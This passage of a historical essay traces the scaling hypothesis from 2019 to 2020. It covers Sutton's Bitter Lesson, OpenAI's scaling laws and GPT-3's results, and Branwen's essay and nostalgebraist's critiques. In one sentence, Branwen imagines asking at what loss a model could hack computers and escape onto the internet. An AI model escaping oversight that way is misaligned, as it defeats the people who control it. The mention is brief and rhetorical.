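Alexander based his case on an analogy and some striking samples, which OpenAI had picked by hand. The analogy gives a reason to expect prediction to yield some understanding, but not an estimate of how much compute a given level of understanding would require. He paid little attention to the comparison between the four sizes of GPT-2, although it was better evidence for his view than any of the samples. The evidence available in 2019 also could not rule out that transformers happened to suit language especially well, in which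 case GPT-2's results would be only weak evidence about scaling neural networks in general.

Gary Marcus, the critic of deep learning whom Taylor had defended, examined GPT-2 at the start of 2020 in The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*. He granted that it worked remarkably well in many ways, and that building a system able to digest internet-scale data was a feat in itself, but he did not accept fluent text as evidence of intelligence. The two sides disagreed over whether a larger model would stop making mistakes, and GPT-2 alone could not settle this because both expected it to make them.

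### Sutton: seventy years of the same lesson

A month after GPT-2's announcement, Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (in which programs learn by trial and error), published *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). He argued that across seventy years of AI research, general methods that make use of more computation had eventually beaten methods that build in human knowledge, "and by a large margin", because computation keeps getting cheaper. In his account, adding expert knowledge improves results at first, but the approach eventually stops improving, and a simpler one that can use more computation overtakes it.

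Sutton gave four cases. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Go programs followed the same course twenty years later, and also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods won a competition in the 1970s against systems full of knowledge about words, sounds and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes. Sutton concluded that researchers should build into machines only the methods that let them make discoveries, rather than what people have already discovered. He named two methods that seemed to scale without limit, search and learning.

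Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" didn't mention GPT-2, and its claim was different from the scaling hypothesis. Sutton was describing what happens over decades as computation gets cheaper, while a lab that scales up a language model decides to spend more now. He did not say that predicting text was the right thing to learn, or how much computation general intelligence would need. All his examples were cases where the general method had already won. He didn't count the cases where it had failed, so his examples don't show how often a bet on computation succeeds.

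Vision is also a less clear example than the others. Sutton acknowledged that modern networks keep convolution, a built-in assumption that the same local pattern can matter anywhere in an image. The blogger who rejected Alexander's extrapolation had used the same networks three days earlier as evidence that each task needs its own design. Sutton instead stressed how little human knowledge remained in them.

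The reach of Sutton's essay still mattered for any argument about secrecy. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen pointed out in his notes on it that Sutton worked at DeepMind as well as the University of Alberta. Advocates of silence would later hope to avoid alerting labs such as DeepMind to scaling, but one of DeepMind's own senior researchers had already made the general case for computation on his public website.

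### Branwen before GPT-3

Gwern Branwen became interested in scale partly by using GPT-2. In 2019 he retrained the smallest version, the only one public at the time, to write English poetry. He listed the project in *2019 News*, his annual summary, which also looked back over the 2010s. By October he was collecting AI papers under the heading "Matters Of Scale", including one on a program that reached grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II and one on a robot hand that OpenAI had trained to solve a Rubik's Cube. Branwen remarked that training the hand in a wide variety of simulations had led to meta-learning.

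That remark already included the second half of the scaling hypothesis, that varied data matters as well as size. His evidence was broader than Alexander's because it came from games and robots as well as text, but each project used a different method, and none had measured scaling curves like those OpenAI published in January 2020. He also made the claim in a heading over a list of links, much less prominently than in the essay he wrote after GPT-3.

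### How people worried about AI risk responded

Some people concerned with AI safety and governance had helped make the release policy. Dario Amodei, whose 2016 paper had set out problems in AI safety, co-wrote the February announcement. So did Miles Brundage, who had come to OpenAI from Bostrom's institute at Oxford. OpenAI also thanked Allan Dafoe, who led the institute's work on AI governance, for comments on a draft. His comments don't imply that he endorsed the policy, but it suited people who had long wanted AI labs to get used to withholding some of their work. OpenAI acknowledged this when it quoted its charter, which predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing.

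GPT-2 also gave hope to one writer on LessWrong, who said in *Implications of GPT-2* that they would not be surprised if a future version could help solve alignment. If a stronger model could write one side of a conversation so well that a human judge took it for a person, it could stand in for a safety researcher. Since generating text takes far less compute than training, it could stand in for a great many. They could work on alignment together using a method Christiano had proposed, in which a person answers a hard question by passing parts of it to copies of themselves, who can do the same. The writer also liked that this route to superintelligence did not automatically lead to a machine single-mindedly pursuing a goal.

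This was a public prediction that language models would become very powerful, and its writer presented it as good news for safety. Five weeks after the announcement, another forum member made predictions about GPT-3, a model OpenAI had not yet announced. Alexander and Sutton also made their cases for prediction and computation without asking whether doing so was wise. That July, Taylor attacked reticence about the reasons for expecting AGI soon, but by then OpenAI had posted one of those reasons on its own website.

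## January–May 2020: The scaling laws and GPT-3

In January 2020, eleven months after GPT-2, OpenAI published measurements of language model performance across a far wider range of sizes than GPT-2's four, with formulas for predicting how larger models would perform. Four months later it announced GPT-3, which tested those predictions with over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2.

### How OpenAI measured the curves

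Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers on WebText2, an enlarged version of GPT-2's collection of pages linked from Reddit. They held out 660 million of its roughly 23 billion tokens for testing. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, excluding the table that turns tokens into numbers, and the training text ranged from 22 million tokens to the full collection. A standard run updated the model's parameters 250,000 times, each time after processing 512 passages of 1,024 tokens. The total was about 131 billion tokens, or roughly six passes through the full collection.

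They then varied parameters, data and compute in turn, making sure that the other two did not hold the model back. Each time the loss followed a power law, meaning that multiplying the factor by ten always multiplied the loss by the same fraction:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076} \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{0.095} \qquad L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of tokens in the training text, and *C* the compute, assuming the lab uses it as efficiently as possible. The constants with a subscript *c* depend on how text is split into tokens and have no deeper meaning. Doubling the text multiplies the loss by about 0.94, and doubling the compute multiplies it by about 0.97.

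The shape of the network had little effect on its loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of GPT-2's design, which had 48 narrower ones. As models grew, their loss on other kinds of text, such as Wikipedia and books, fell at nearly the same rate as their loss on the kind of text they were trained on. LSTMs, an older type of network, predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as transformers but did worse on the later ones.

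Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had reported similar power laws in 2017. Kaplan and colleagues compared theirs to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature without describing its molecules. They hoped someone would find the underlying theory. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still calls the reason for the power law unclear.

### What a hundred times the compute buys

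Since the loss falls as compute to the power of −0.05, a lab that spends a hundred times as much compute multiplies its loss by

$$100^{-0.05} = 10^{-0.1} \approx 0.79$$

A hundredfold increase in training compute, roughly the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, therefore reduces the loss by about a fifth. For an increase from 36 to 3,640 petaflop/s-days, the formula gives a fall from about 3.2 bits per token to 2.5. The probability that the model typically assigns to the correct token rises from 11 per cent to 17 per cent.

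The fall is more significant than it looks. A token in WebText2 averages 4.3 characters, so the fall is about 0.15 bits per character, more than seven times the gain from always getting the pronoun right in Branwen's ice-cream sentence.

A new ability can appear with almost no change in the loss because the loss is an average over all tokens, and any one skill affects only a few of them. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and that the probability a model gives to the right answer rises from 1% to nearly 100%. The loss on each of those tokens falls by about 6.6 bits, but the average loss falls by less than 0.001 bits, which is too little to notice on a graph.

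Nobody can infer a model's abilities from its forecast loss, because better grammar, more factual knowledge and correct arithmetic all lower the same number. Kaplan and colleagues compared this to economic growth, whose smooth total does not show which technologies produced it.

### How to divide the compute

A lab with a fixed amount of compute can train a small model for a long time or a large one for less. Training reduces a model's loss quickly at first and then more slowly. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that the best use of compute was to train a larger model and stop while its loss was still about 10 per cent above the level where it would settle. With ten times the compute, a lab should make the model about five times larger and train it on only about twice as much text.

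This advice does not contradict the exponents, although *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that it seems to at first because the loss falls faster with data than with parameters. The data exponent describes what happens when a large model runs out of text. A lab with plenty of text but limited compute instead has to choose between training its model for longer and starting with a bigger one.

The advice also implied a limit, because a lab whose models grow much faster than their training text will eventually have too little text to reach the loss that the compute formula gives. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that their formulas would contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and that the laws must break down by that point. GPT-3 used over a third of that compute, so its loss could plausibly have departed from the trend.

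Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues corrected OpenAI's recipe for scaling in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). After training over 400 models, they found that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. They trained their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed both GPT-3 and a 280-billion-parameter model that had used the same compute as Chinchilla. The correction strengthened the case for scaling, since a given amount of compute could achieve more than OpenAI's recipe had suggested.

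### GPT-3 and the test of the forecast

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3 in May. The model had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as the largest earlier dense language model, a 17-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. Its design was close to GPT-2's, and most of its training text came from a filtered archive of web pages, with the rest from WebText2, books and Wikipedia. To compare models of different sizes, OpenAI trained eight versions, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each.

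The compute follows from the rule of six operations per parameter per token:

$$6 \times (1.746 \times 10^{11}) \times (3 \times 10^{11}) \approx 3.14 \times 10^{23}$$

Training GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, compared with tens for GPT-2. *The Scaling Hypothesis* estimates the cost at about $5 million, and the compute at only twice OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. Even so, after a bug left some test questions in GPT-3's training text, Brown and colleagues decided that they could not afford to train the model again. They instead rescored the tests using only questions they were confident the model had not seen, and most scores barely changed.

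OpenAI followed its own advice on dividing compute between model size and training data. The 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 took about as much compute to train as Facebook's 355-million-parameter RoBERTa-Large because OpenAI trained it on less than a sixth as many tokens.

Brown and colleagues plotted the loss of the eight models, together with six much smaller ones, against training compute. The points stayed close to the power law for two orders of magnitude beyond the range in the January paper. They reported "only a slight (if any) departure" from it, but elsewhere conceded that the curve might bend slightly. This was strong evidence for the law, because the points could easily have strayed far from it. Branwen admitted that he had taken the results of other large models as a sign that the curves were already starting to bend.

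The GPT-3 paper's contributions list credits Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with initially predicting that a giant language model would keep improving. It also names Ilya Sutskever, a founder of OpenAI, as an early advocate of scaling, and credits Dario Amodei with designing and leading the research. Kaplan, McCandlish and Amodei, who all worked on the January paper, therefore also influenced how OpenAI spent its compute.

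### What the larger models could do

To test few-shot learning, OpenAI usually put between 10 and 100 solved examples into the prompt, followed by a new question.

The benefit of model size was clearest in arithmetic. Brown and colleagues put 50 solved examples in each prompt and counted only exact answers as correct.

| Parameters | Two-digit addition (% correct) | Three-digit addition (% correct) | Two-digit multiplication (% correct) |
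|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 350 million | 4.1 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| 760 million | 3.5 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9 | 0.8 | 4.3 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 0.9 | 6.1 |
| 13 billion | 55.5 | 8.4 | 7.1 |
| 175 billion | 100.0 | 80.4 | 29.2 |

The results from the six smallest models would have given a forecaster little reason to expect that a larger one could add. Accuracy on two-digit addition then rose from 12 to 56 per cent when the model doubled in size, while the loss kept falling smoothly.

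The jump in three-digit addition is harder to interpret. OpenAI trained no GPT-3 models between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the results cannot show whether the ability appeared suddenly or gradually over that range. The scoring also makes the jump look more sudden than it was, because an answer with two of three digits right gets no credit.

To check whether GPT-3 had memorised the sums, Brown and colleagues searched its training text for the three-digit problems in the test. They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. The model's wrong answers often came from mistakes such as not carrying a one, which they took as a sign that it was trying to do the calculation.

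GPT-3's results on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, bore on a current dispute over whether to keep making models larger. GPT-2 had scored 63 per cent. Yonatan Bisk and colleagues had recently pointed out that, of two later record-holders, one was twice the size of the other but scored only 1.5 points higher. They argued that making models and datasets vastly larger was not the way forward. GPT-3 raised the record from 68 to 76 per cent without examples in the prompt and reached 86 per cent with them. The same format with examples lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20 points, so the larger model was better at using a prompt as well as at predicting text.

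Brown and colleagues also tested whether people could tell GPT-3's news articles from real ones. About 80 Americans read a mixture of short articles by journalists and by the model, and were right 52 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. A separate group was right 86 per cent of the time about articles from a deliberately bad model.

GPT-3 also had clear weaknesses. It could almost never reverse the letters of a word, and it had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge. On a hard test of whether one sentence implies another, it scored 40 per cent, where guessing gives 33. Brown and colleagues did not know how much GPT-3 learned from the examples in a few-shot prompt. They thought it probably learned to unscramble words from the prompt, since such puzzles are unlikely to occur in its training text, but that it must have learned to translate during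 training, so the examples might only help it recognise the task.

### What OpenAI said publicly, and where it stopped

Kaplan and colleagues published the scaling laws in January 2020, four months before GPT-3 appeared. They wrote that their results "strongly suggest that larger models will continue to perform better", and they recommended more research on splitting large networks across many processors. A rival lab that believed the results could use the paper to predict the gains from scale, decide how to divide its compute, and guide its engineering. Kaplan and colleagues also thanked Ajeya Cotra, among others, for discussions and comments on drafts, so at least one researcher at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI safety, knew about the results early.

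OpenAI did not publicly endorse the scaling hypothesis in either paper. Brown and colleagues warned that scaling up any model trained only to predict text might eventually reach the limits of that training goal, or might already be doing so. The goal gives every token equal weight, regardless of importance, and provides no experience of the physical world. They thought labs would probably have to add something else, such as learning from human judgements, reinforcement learning or images. They concluded only that very large language models "may be an important ingredient" in general language systems. They left readers to extend this claim to general intelligence, and people later argued about whether to do so in public.

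"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, concentrated its discussion of harm on misuse and bias, with a short passage on energy. After GPT-2's release, OpenAI had monitored forums where people discuss disinformation and fraud, and had found some talk of using language models but no successful use. The paper did not set out to examine a race between labs, which was the main fear of those who wanted silence about scaling.

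### A quiet reception

Unlike GPT-2, GPT-3 at first caused hardly any public argument. According to Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis*, OpenAI released the paper without a blog post or media campaign, it met "remarkably little interest from researchers", and most of the few public comments were dismissive. Branwen was already enthusiastic about scale and may have underrated the interest among people who said nothing. But his account is at least consistent with the release, since in May outsiders could read a long technical paper and some samples but could not try GPT-3 themselves.

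This changed in the summer, when OpenAI began giving selected users access through an API, a service that let them send text to the model and get back a continuation. Branwen writes in the current introduction to his essay, which he must have revised after that, that GPT-3 finally drew some public attention once people could experiment with it. In July Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that the hype had gone too far and that the model still had serious weaknesses and made silly mistakes.

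Many more people thus noticed a demonstration than had noticed the curves that forecast it. In May, Branwen said he was writing about GPT-3 in more depth than usual because the paper was still attracting little attention.

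## May 2020: Gwern Branwen's essay and its critics

Branwen first published his account of GPT-3 as a section of his monthly newsletter, *May 2020 News* (2020), and later moved it to its own page, *The Scaling Hypothesis*. The essay is usually dated 28 May 2020, but Branwen kept revising it. One passage is dated to three months after GPT-3, others to October and December 2020, and an editor's note to October 2025.

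### Few-shot learning as the surprise

Few-shot learning impressed Branwen more than the falling loss did. OpenAI had not designed GPT-3 to pick up new tasks from a prompt, and many researchers believed this ability would need a special architecture. Branwen concluded that it could come from model size and varied data alone.

Branwen also thought the standard tests had missed most of what was new. A reader could not have predicted from GPT-3's score on LAMBADA that it would write jokes or mostly correct JavaScript programming tutorials. The model was crude by the standards of 2020. It used a design from early 2018, learned only from text, and could take in only a short passage at a time. He saw this as a reason to expect further progress, because a lab could improve the design and training as well as enlarge the model.

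### Problems that shrink as networks grow

Branwen's name for the wider pattern is the "blessings of scale". In most research, small problems are easy and large ones are hard. In deep learning, he argued, a network often learns faster, more reliably and more generally when the network, the data and the problem all get bigger. He gave examples from many fields:

- OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 learned stably when each update used millions of samples.
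- A type of image generator that is usually hard to train became stable on a very large collection of pictures.
- Large image classifiers made mistakes more like those that people make.
- In CoinRun, a video game for testing generalisation, agents that practised on hundreds of levels mastered those levels but got worse at others. Agents that practised on thousands began to solve levels they had never seen.

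CoinRun is the most informative of Branwen's examples because the main change was in the number of levels. The others involve different methods and tasks, and like Sutton, he collected successes without counting failures. His list shows that the pattern is common, but not how often a lab can rely on it.

### Why a large network might generalise

A network with billions of parameters could simply memorise much of its training data, so it is puzzling that large networks generalise at all. Branwen did not claim that anyone had settled this question. He suggested an answer that combines several lines of research:

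1. A large network contains a vast number of possible smaller solutions, which he calls sub-models.
2. Training finds the sub-models that memorise examples or rely on superficial cues first, because they are the easiest to learn. If the data are few or repetitive, it gets no further.
3. As the data become more varied, a memorising sub-model has to store more and more cases. It either becomes very large or makes mistakes.
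4. A sub-model that works out the answer stays the same size however many cases there are. Eventually it predicts better than the others, and training favours it.

Branwen's main example is addition. A network could probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure for adding would take up, so memorising is the better solution for a small set of sums. GPT-3's training text contained far too many sums for that. Branwen explained few-shot learning in the same way. When a text contains countless slightly different tasks, a general method for working out the current task takes up less space than a separate solution for each. He guessed that GPT-2 was too small to learn such a method, or that OpenAI had not trained it for long enough.

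This account fits the sharp rise in GPT-3's arithmetic scores and OpenAI's finding that very few of the test sums appeared in the training text. But Branwen offered it after seeing the results, and it does not predict how large a model must be before it learns the general solution. He also noted in a footnote that GPT-3 splits numbers into tokens in a way that obscures their digits, and that users had improved its five-digit addition by adding commas. Some of the gain from size may therefore have come from larger models coping better with awkwardly tokenized numbers.

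### Why predicting text should require understanding

Branwen calls the next part of the argument the pretraining thesis. People's writing depends on logic, cause and effect, and facts such as that objects still exist when nobody is looking at them. Once a model has learned spelling and common phrases, it can reduce its errors only by learning about whatever the text describes. For example, it has to remember that a character died ten sentences ago, or work out what each guest at a dinner party is plotting. Branwen argues that a model that did all this as well as a person could replace people in any writing job.

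Branwen used an analogy with people to explain why the last small gains might matter most. Nearly everyone can pick up a mug or walk down the stairs, so people differ mainly in how they handle rare and difficult choices. One bad decision among millions can put someone in prison. A small average improvement is therefore very valuable if it comes from handling those choices better.

His estimate of how far GPT-3 had come contains a mistake. He compared a loss of about 3.3 for GPT-2 with about 1.73 for GPT-3 and concluded that the loss had halved. But the first figure is in bits, which use base-2 logarithms, and the formula behind the second uses natural logarithms. GPT-3's loss in bits was

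$$\frac{1.73}{\ln 2} \approx 2.5$$

so the fall was about a quarter. Correcting this strengthens his case. He projected that a thousandfold increase in compute would cut the loss by about another 30 per cent, which he presented as a smaller step than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. It would in fact be slightly larger.

Branwen also roughly estimated the compute needed to predict text as well as a person. He assumed that GPT-3's error was about twice a person's, and the formula gave 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. If the largest training runs kept doubling in compute every 3.4 months, a lab would reach that level in about 2027. He put the cost at around $10 trillion in 2020 prices, falling to about $1 billion by 2038 as training became cheaper. He called this extrapolation irresponsible. By his own figures, human-level prediction was far beyond the next model, so his short-term case depended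 on useful abilities appearing before models reached that level.

### The strong and weak scaling hypotheses

*The Scaling Hypothesis* sets out a strong form of the hypothesis. Once researchers have a network design that works at any size and suits many kinds of input, as the brain seems to, they can simply train ever larger networks. Attention, the mechanism at the centre of transformers, is one example of such a design. According to the hypothesis, more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as networks grow because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. Branwen compared larger networks to the human brain, which looks much like a scaled-up primate brain.

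The weak scaling hypothesis, which Branwen attributed to DeepMind, is that researchers must first find the right algorithm for each function, such as memory or exploration. They can then scale up these pieces, so a human-level system would be a larger version of a rat-level one.

Under the strong scaling hypothesis, a lab would buy compute because it produces new abilities directly, while under the weak one it would do so to help researchers search for algorithms, and progress would depend on what they find.

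The strong scaling hypothesis is broader than the claim that predicting text is enough. Branwen expected future systems to learn from images and video too, and he described OpenAI as betting on simple reinforcement learning as well as large networks. Adding images, video or reinforcement learning to a language model is therefore consistent with his hypothesis. The hypothesis would be weakened if progress stopped until researchers invented a series of specialised modules.

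### The cost argument

Some researchers thought GPT-3 was already too expensive to be an example for the field to follow. Branwen replied that they were comparing it with the wrong budgets, since about $5 million is a lot for a university laboratory but little for a government or a large company. He suggested that a model a hundred times larger might cost up to 1% as much as the Manhattan Project, which came to about $28 billion in today's money. His figure was rough, since a hundred times GPT-3's cost is $500 million, or nearly 2%, but that is still a small fraction of the project's cost.

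Gwern also expected the price of training to fall. In the May newsletter, he cited an OpenAI analysis by Hernandez and Brown, who found that training a network to the level of AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, now took 44 times less compute. A lab also pays for training only once, and can then use the same model for many tasks that would otherwise each need their own data, researchers and training runs.

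This argument shows that a much larger model was affordable, but whether it was worth buying depended on the rest of the essay.

### The attack on public forecasts

Branwen was harshest about AI researchers who had assured the public that general intelligence was far away. He argued that they had no coherent model of progress, could not explain why GPT-3 was possible, and did not learn from their failed predictions. He thought they mainly wanted to keep the public calm and remain respectable. Because they would have said the same things whether or not the scaling hypothesis was true, he considered their comments on AI risk meaningless. Taylor had made the reverse charge in 2019, when she suspected that people predicted AI soon because it helped them raise money.

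Branwen contrasted these researchers with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who argued in 1998 that AI had stalled because computers were too weak. Moravec expected affordable machines to reach the level of a lizard or a mouse in the 2010s and to rival a human in the 2020s. Branwen also cited the computer scientist Peter Norvig, who as a graduate student around 1981 tried to train a neural network on a real problem. It had not worked after a night and another day, so he and his friends gave up. The method looked like a failure partly because no one then had enough computing power to test it. Branwen calculated that a 2020 graphics chip could do the same computation in less than a thousandth of a second.

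Branwen fairly asked anyone who was sure that AI was far off what specific task or number would change their mind. But his charge was too sweeping. Bisk and colleagues, for example, had based their case against ever larger models on published scores, and GPT-3's results directly addressed that case. Branwen's own record was also mixed, since he too had doubted that the curves would hold. He said he did not know what future models would learn, though he guessed that they would solve benchmarks such as WinoGrande, a large set of pronoun puzzles, by the time they reached 10 trillion parameters.

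### A forecast of little effect

In the essay's summary, Branwen doubted that GPT-3 would change many organisations' plans, "much less kick off an 'arms race'", because the scaling hypothesis was so unpopular and so hard to prove in advance.

That sentence mentions the public's access to GPT-3, so its present form dates from after May. New Savanna (2020), a blog sceptical of scaling, copied it word for word in a post that also quotes tweets from 30 October. Branwen therefore wrote it between the summer and the end of October 2020. He may have written something similar in May, but he certainly held this view by the autumn, when he had also seen how companies responded. On 26 October he noted that nobody had yet built a comparable model even as large as Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter one, which predated GPT-3.

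The forecast suggests that Branwen saw little danger in publishing. If GPT-3 itself would not start a race, an essay about it was even less likely to. He did not state this reasoning, though, and elsewhere in the essay he left the question open by asking whether GPT-3 would start an arms race.

### A disappointing paper

nostalgebraist (2020), a pseudonymous blogger who worked on language processing and ran a GPT-2 bot on Tumblr, posted *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* within days of the release. He admired these models, but thought OpenAI's paper taught readers little that was new. GPT-2 had shown that larger transformers could do surprising things. Several groups had since built still larger ones, and GPT-3 was the next step.

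He was most sceptical about few-shot learning. On SuperGLUE, a set of difficult language tests, GPT-3 did better with one example than with none, but further examples added little. Smaller models that had been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on labelled examples of a task, generally still did better than GPT-3. He predicted that people would always prefer fine-tuning.

The arithmetic results also puzzled him. He asked what the last of the 50 solved sums in each prompt could teach the model that the first 49 had not. If GPT-3 had learned arithmetic during training, it barely needed examples. If it could infer the rules of an unfamiliar system from a few examples, he argued, that would be a remarkable form of general reasoning, and OpenAI should have tested it directly. He suggested using made-up versions of arithmetic in which the plus sign meant something else. The closest test in the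 paper used invented words, such as "farduddle" for jumping up and down very fast. GPT-3 used the words correctly in all six attempts, but OpenAI gave the test little space.

In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that confirming a prediction was important in itself, because the GPT-2 paper had only suggested that larger models would be more capable. Another commenter, dxu, listed eight tests on which GPT-3's scores stayed flat or erratic as the model grew, then rose. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, scores barely changed between 2.6 and 13 billion parameters, then jumped at 175 billion. So dxu argued that a plateau might mean only that a model was not yet large enough. nostalgebraist thought most of these jumps were noise. The graphs covered too few model sizes to settle the matter.

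He later withdrew some of his criticism. He no longer cared whether the model deserved the name GPT-3, and admitted that he had assumed, without enough evidence, that scaled-up transformers were basically like smaller ones. He still thought that calling few-shot learning "meta-learning" had confused people.

### Larger but not smarter?

nostalgebraist developed his case in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), which he wrote in July 2021 and posted unfinished that November. He broke the enthusiasts' argument into four claims:

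1. Labs can keep reducing the loss by adding compute and data.
2. The loss might keep falling until only the true randomness of text remains.
3. A model that had learned every pattern in text would have a large share of all human abilities.
4. Models gain intelligence quickly enough, as the loss falls, for this to matter in practice.

Nostalgebraist accepted everything except the claim about speed. In his view, even if scaling eventually led to general intelligence, it might take ten times more compute or 10^100 times more. Enthusiasts argued that GPT-3 was already much smarter than GPT-2, but he doubted that anyone had shown this.

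His first reason was that a prompt is a poor test of ability. A model trained to continue text will imitate ignorant writers as well as knowledgeable ones, so it may answer wrongly only because it has misjudged what the user wants. A larger model may score higher because it is better at the task or because it is better at guessing what the task is. He cited experiments by another pseudonymous writer, janus, on translating French into English. Without examples, GPT-3 often failed because it did not attempt a translation. Once a prompt made the task clear, further examples helped little, which supports Brown and colleagues' suspicion about translation.

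He also pointed out that a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a model about 500 times smaller than GPT-3, did about as well on most of OpenAI's tests. Either GPT-3 had learned much more than the prompts revealed, or most of its extra size had added little.

His second reason was that the training loss penalises a model most for what it predicts worst, so extra capacity goes first to its weakest areas, and its abilities tend to improve together and gradually. He concluded that scaling mostly "de-noises" abilities that smaller models already have. He tested this by giving models a list of American presidents and checking how they ranked possible next names. Small models often ranked the right president in their top ten but not first.

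nostalgebraist had read tens of thousands of samples from these models, and thought larger ones simply went longer before writing something absurd. In one GPT-3 sample, a summary of a Harry Potter film, Dumbledore dies, reappears alive in the hospital wing, and then the text turns into a bland film review. nostalgebraist predicted that future models would be very useful but "banal". He thought they would not be smart in any way that GPT-3 was not, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning.

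In the comments, janus gave the best argument against expecting only gradual gains. Many tasks take a long chain of steps, and one mistake can ruin the result. If a model gets each of 100 steps right with probability *p*, it completes the task with probability *p*^100:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

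A smooth improvement at each step can therefore turn a task from practically impossible to routine. nostalgebraist had not considered this argument. He replied that models' ordinary writing also takes many steps and had improved smoothly, perhaps because an odd word choice rarely ruins a text. But he thought the argument might explain the jump in arithmetic.

janus also supported part of his criticism. GPT-3 sorted short lists of numbers correctly 28 per cent of the time when janus described the task in English, 50 per cent with ten examples, and 76 per cent when the prompt looked like documentation for a programming language. The last prompt contained no extra information about how to sort, so the ability was there but the other prompts hid much of it.

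When nostalgebraist posted the essay, he added a correction. BIG-Bench, a large project to test how models' abilities grow with size, had presented early results for four tasks. Performance improved smoothly on two of them and suddenly, at around 100 billion parameters, on the other two.

### Was GPT-3 predictable?

That same November, Christiano and Yudkowsky were publicly debating whether AI would advance smoothly or in jumps. Christiano said GPT-3 was much closer to his expectations than to Yudkowsky's. Another participant supported him with a chart of scores on the Penn Treebank, an old test of text prediction. On the chart, GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the trend.

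Branwen replied that people cared about GPT-3 because of its new abilities, which the chart did not predict, and not because of its Penn Treebank score. He imagined asking someone who forecasts AI with such charts at what loss a model could hack computers and escape onto the internet, at what size few-shot learning would appear, and which ability would come next. The forecaster could answer only by extending the line. Branwen thought the smooth overall curve was probably the sum of hundreds or thousands of separate abilities, each of which improved in a burst and then levelled off.

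Christiano agreed that people's surprise at GPT-3 was genuine. He thought GPT-3 had shown that trends would continue where pessimists had, for weak reasons, expected them to break. He also said that forecasters usually extrapolate scores on tasks they care about, not just the loss. Another commenter noted that in Google's chatbot tests, people's ratings of how sensible and specific the replies were had risen almost in a straight line as text prediction improved. This side challenged its opponents to name a future jump and bet on it.

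Both sides had a point, because they were predicting different things. As janus's calculation shows, a trend in single-step accuracy can be predictable even when the date at which a whole task becomes feasible is not. But Christiano made his claim that GPT-3 fitted his expectations after the fact. When Branwen asked for a forecast from 2018 that few-shot learning would appear at about GPT-3's size, the participant with the chart had none. Branwen had also demanded written predictions from the sceptics in his essay.

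### Which objections later models answered

nostalgebraist's prediction about fine-tuning failed first. He had assumed that nobody would use few-shot prompts in practice, and he later wrote that the API had taken him by surprise.

Forecasts that GPT-3's scores would level off also did badly. *Predictions for GPT-N*, by a forum member, extended the curves for 63 variants of OpenAI's tests and concluded that scaling would not bring fantastic results on several of them, though its author warned that eight model sizes gave only a rough indication. One of these tests was HellaSwag, which asks which sentence most plausibly continues a passage. GPT-3 had scored 79 per cent on it, and OpenAI reported 95 per cent for GPT-4 in 2023. GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 in more than size, so the result does not isolate the effect of size, but it does show that the apparent ceiling was not real.

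Nostalgebraist's prediction that little would come of models' abstract reasoning has held up worst. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. These results count against the prediction, but both companies had also used reinforcement learning to train their models, so the results do not show that predicting text at a larger scale would have been enough.

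Branwen's note of October 2025 raises the same issue. In 2020 he had asked whether GPT-3 would start an arms race leading to models a hundred times larger, trained on text, video and images, at the core of agents that learned and planned across thousands of tasks, such as coding. In the note he answered, "Roughly, yes." This is his own assessment, and it contradicts the forecast in his summary that an arms race was unlikely. It also fits the broad version of the strong hypothesis, since the systems he described combined scale with other simple training methods.

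Two of the objections hold regardless of how good later models became. nostalgebraist was right that a score from a prompt reflects both a model's ability and its skill at guessing the task, so it is hard to measure how much of a gain came from size. Branwen's objection to trendlines also holds. The cause of the power law was still unclear in 2025, so forecasters have little help in predicting which abilities will appear at a given loss. That difficulty applies to Branwen's own expectations as much as to Christiano's.

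## July 2020: Andy Jones argues that far larger models were already affordable

Branwen doubted that GPT-3 would start an arms race, but one of his readers, Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher in London, expected it to start one within months. Jones wrote that "AI anxiety" first appeared in his diary on 3 June 2020, beside a link to Branwen's May newsletter. On 27 July he posted *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020) on LessWrong.

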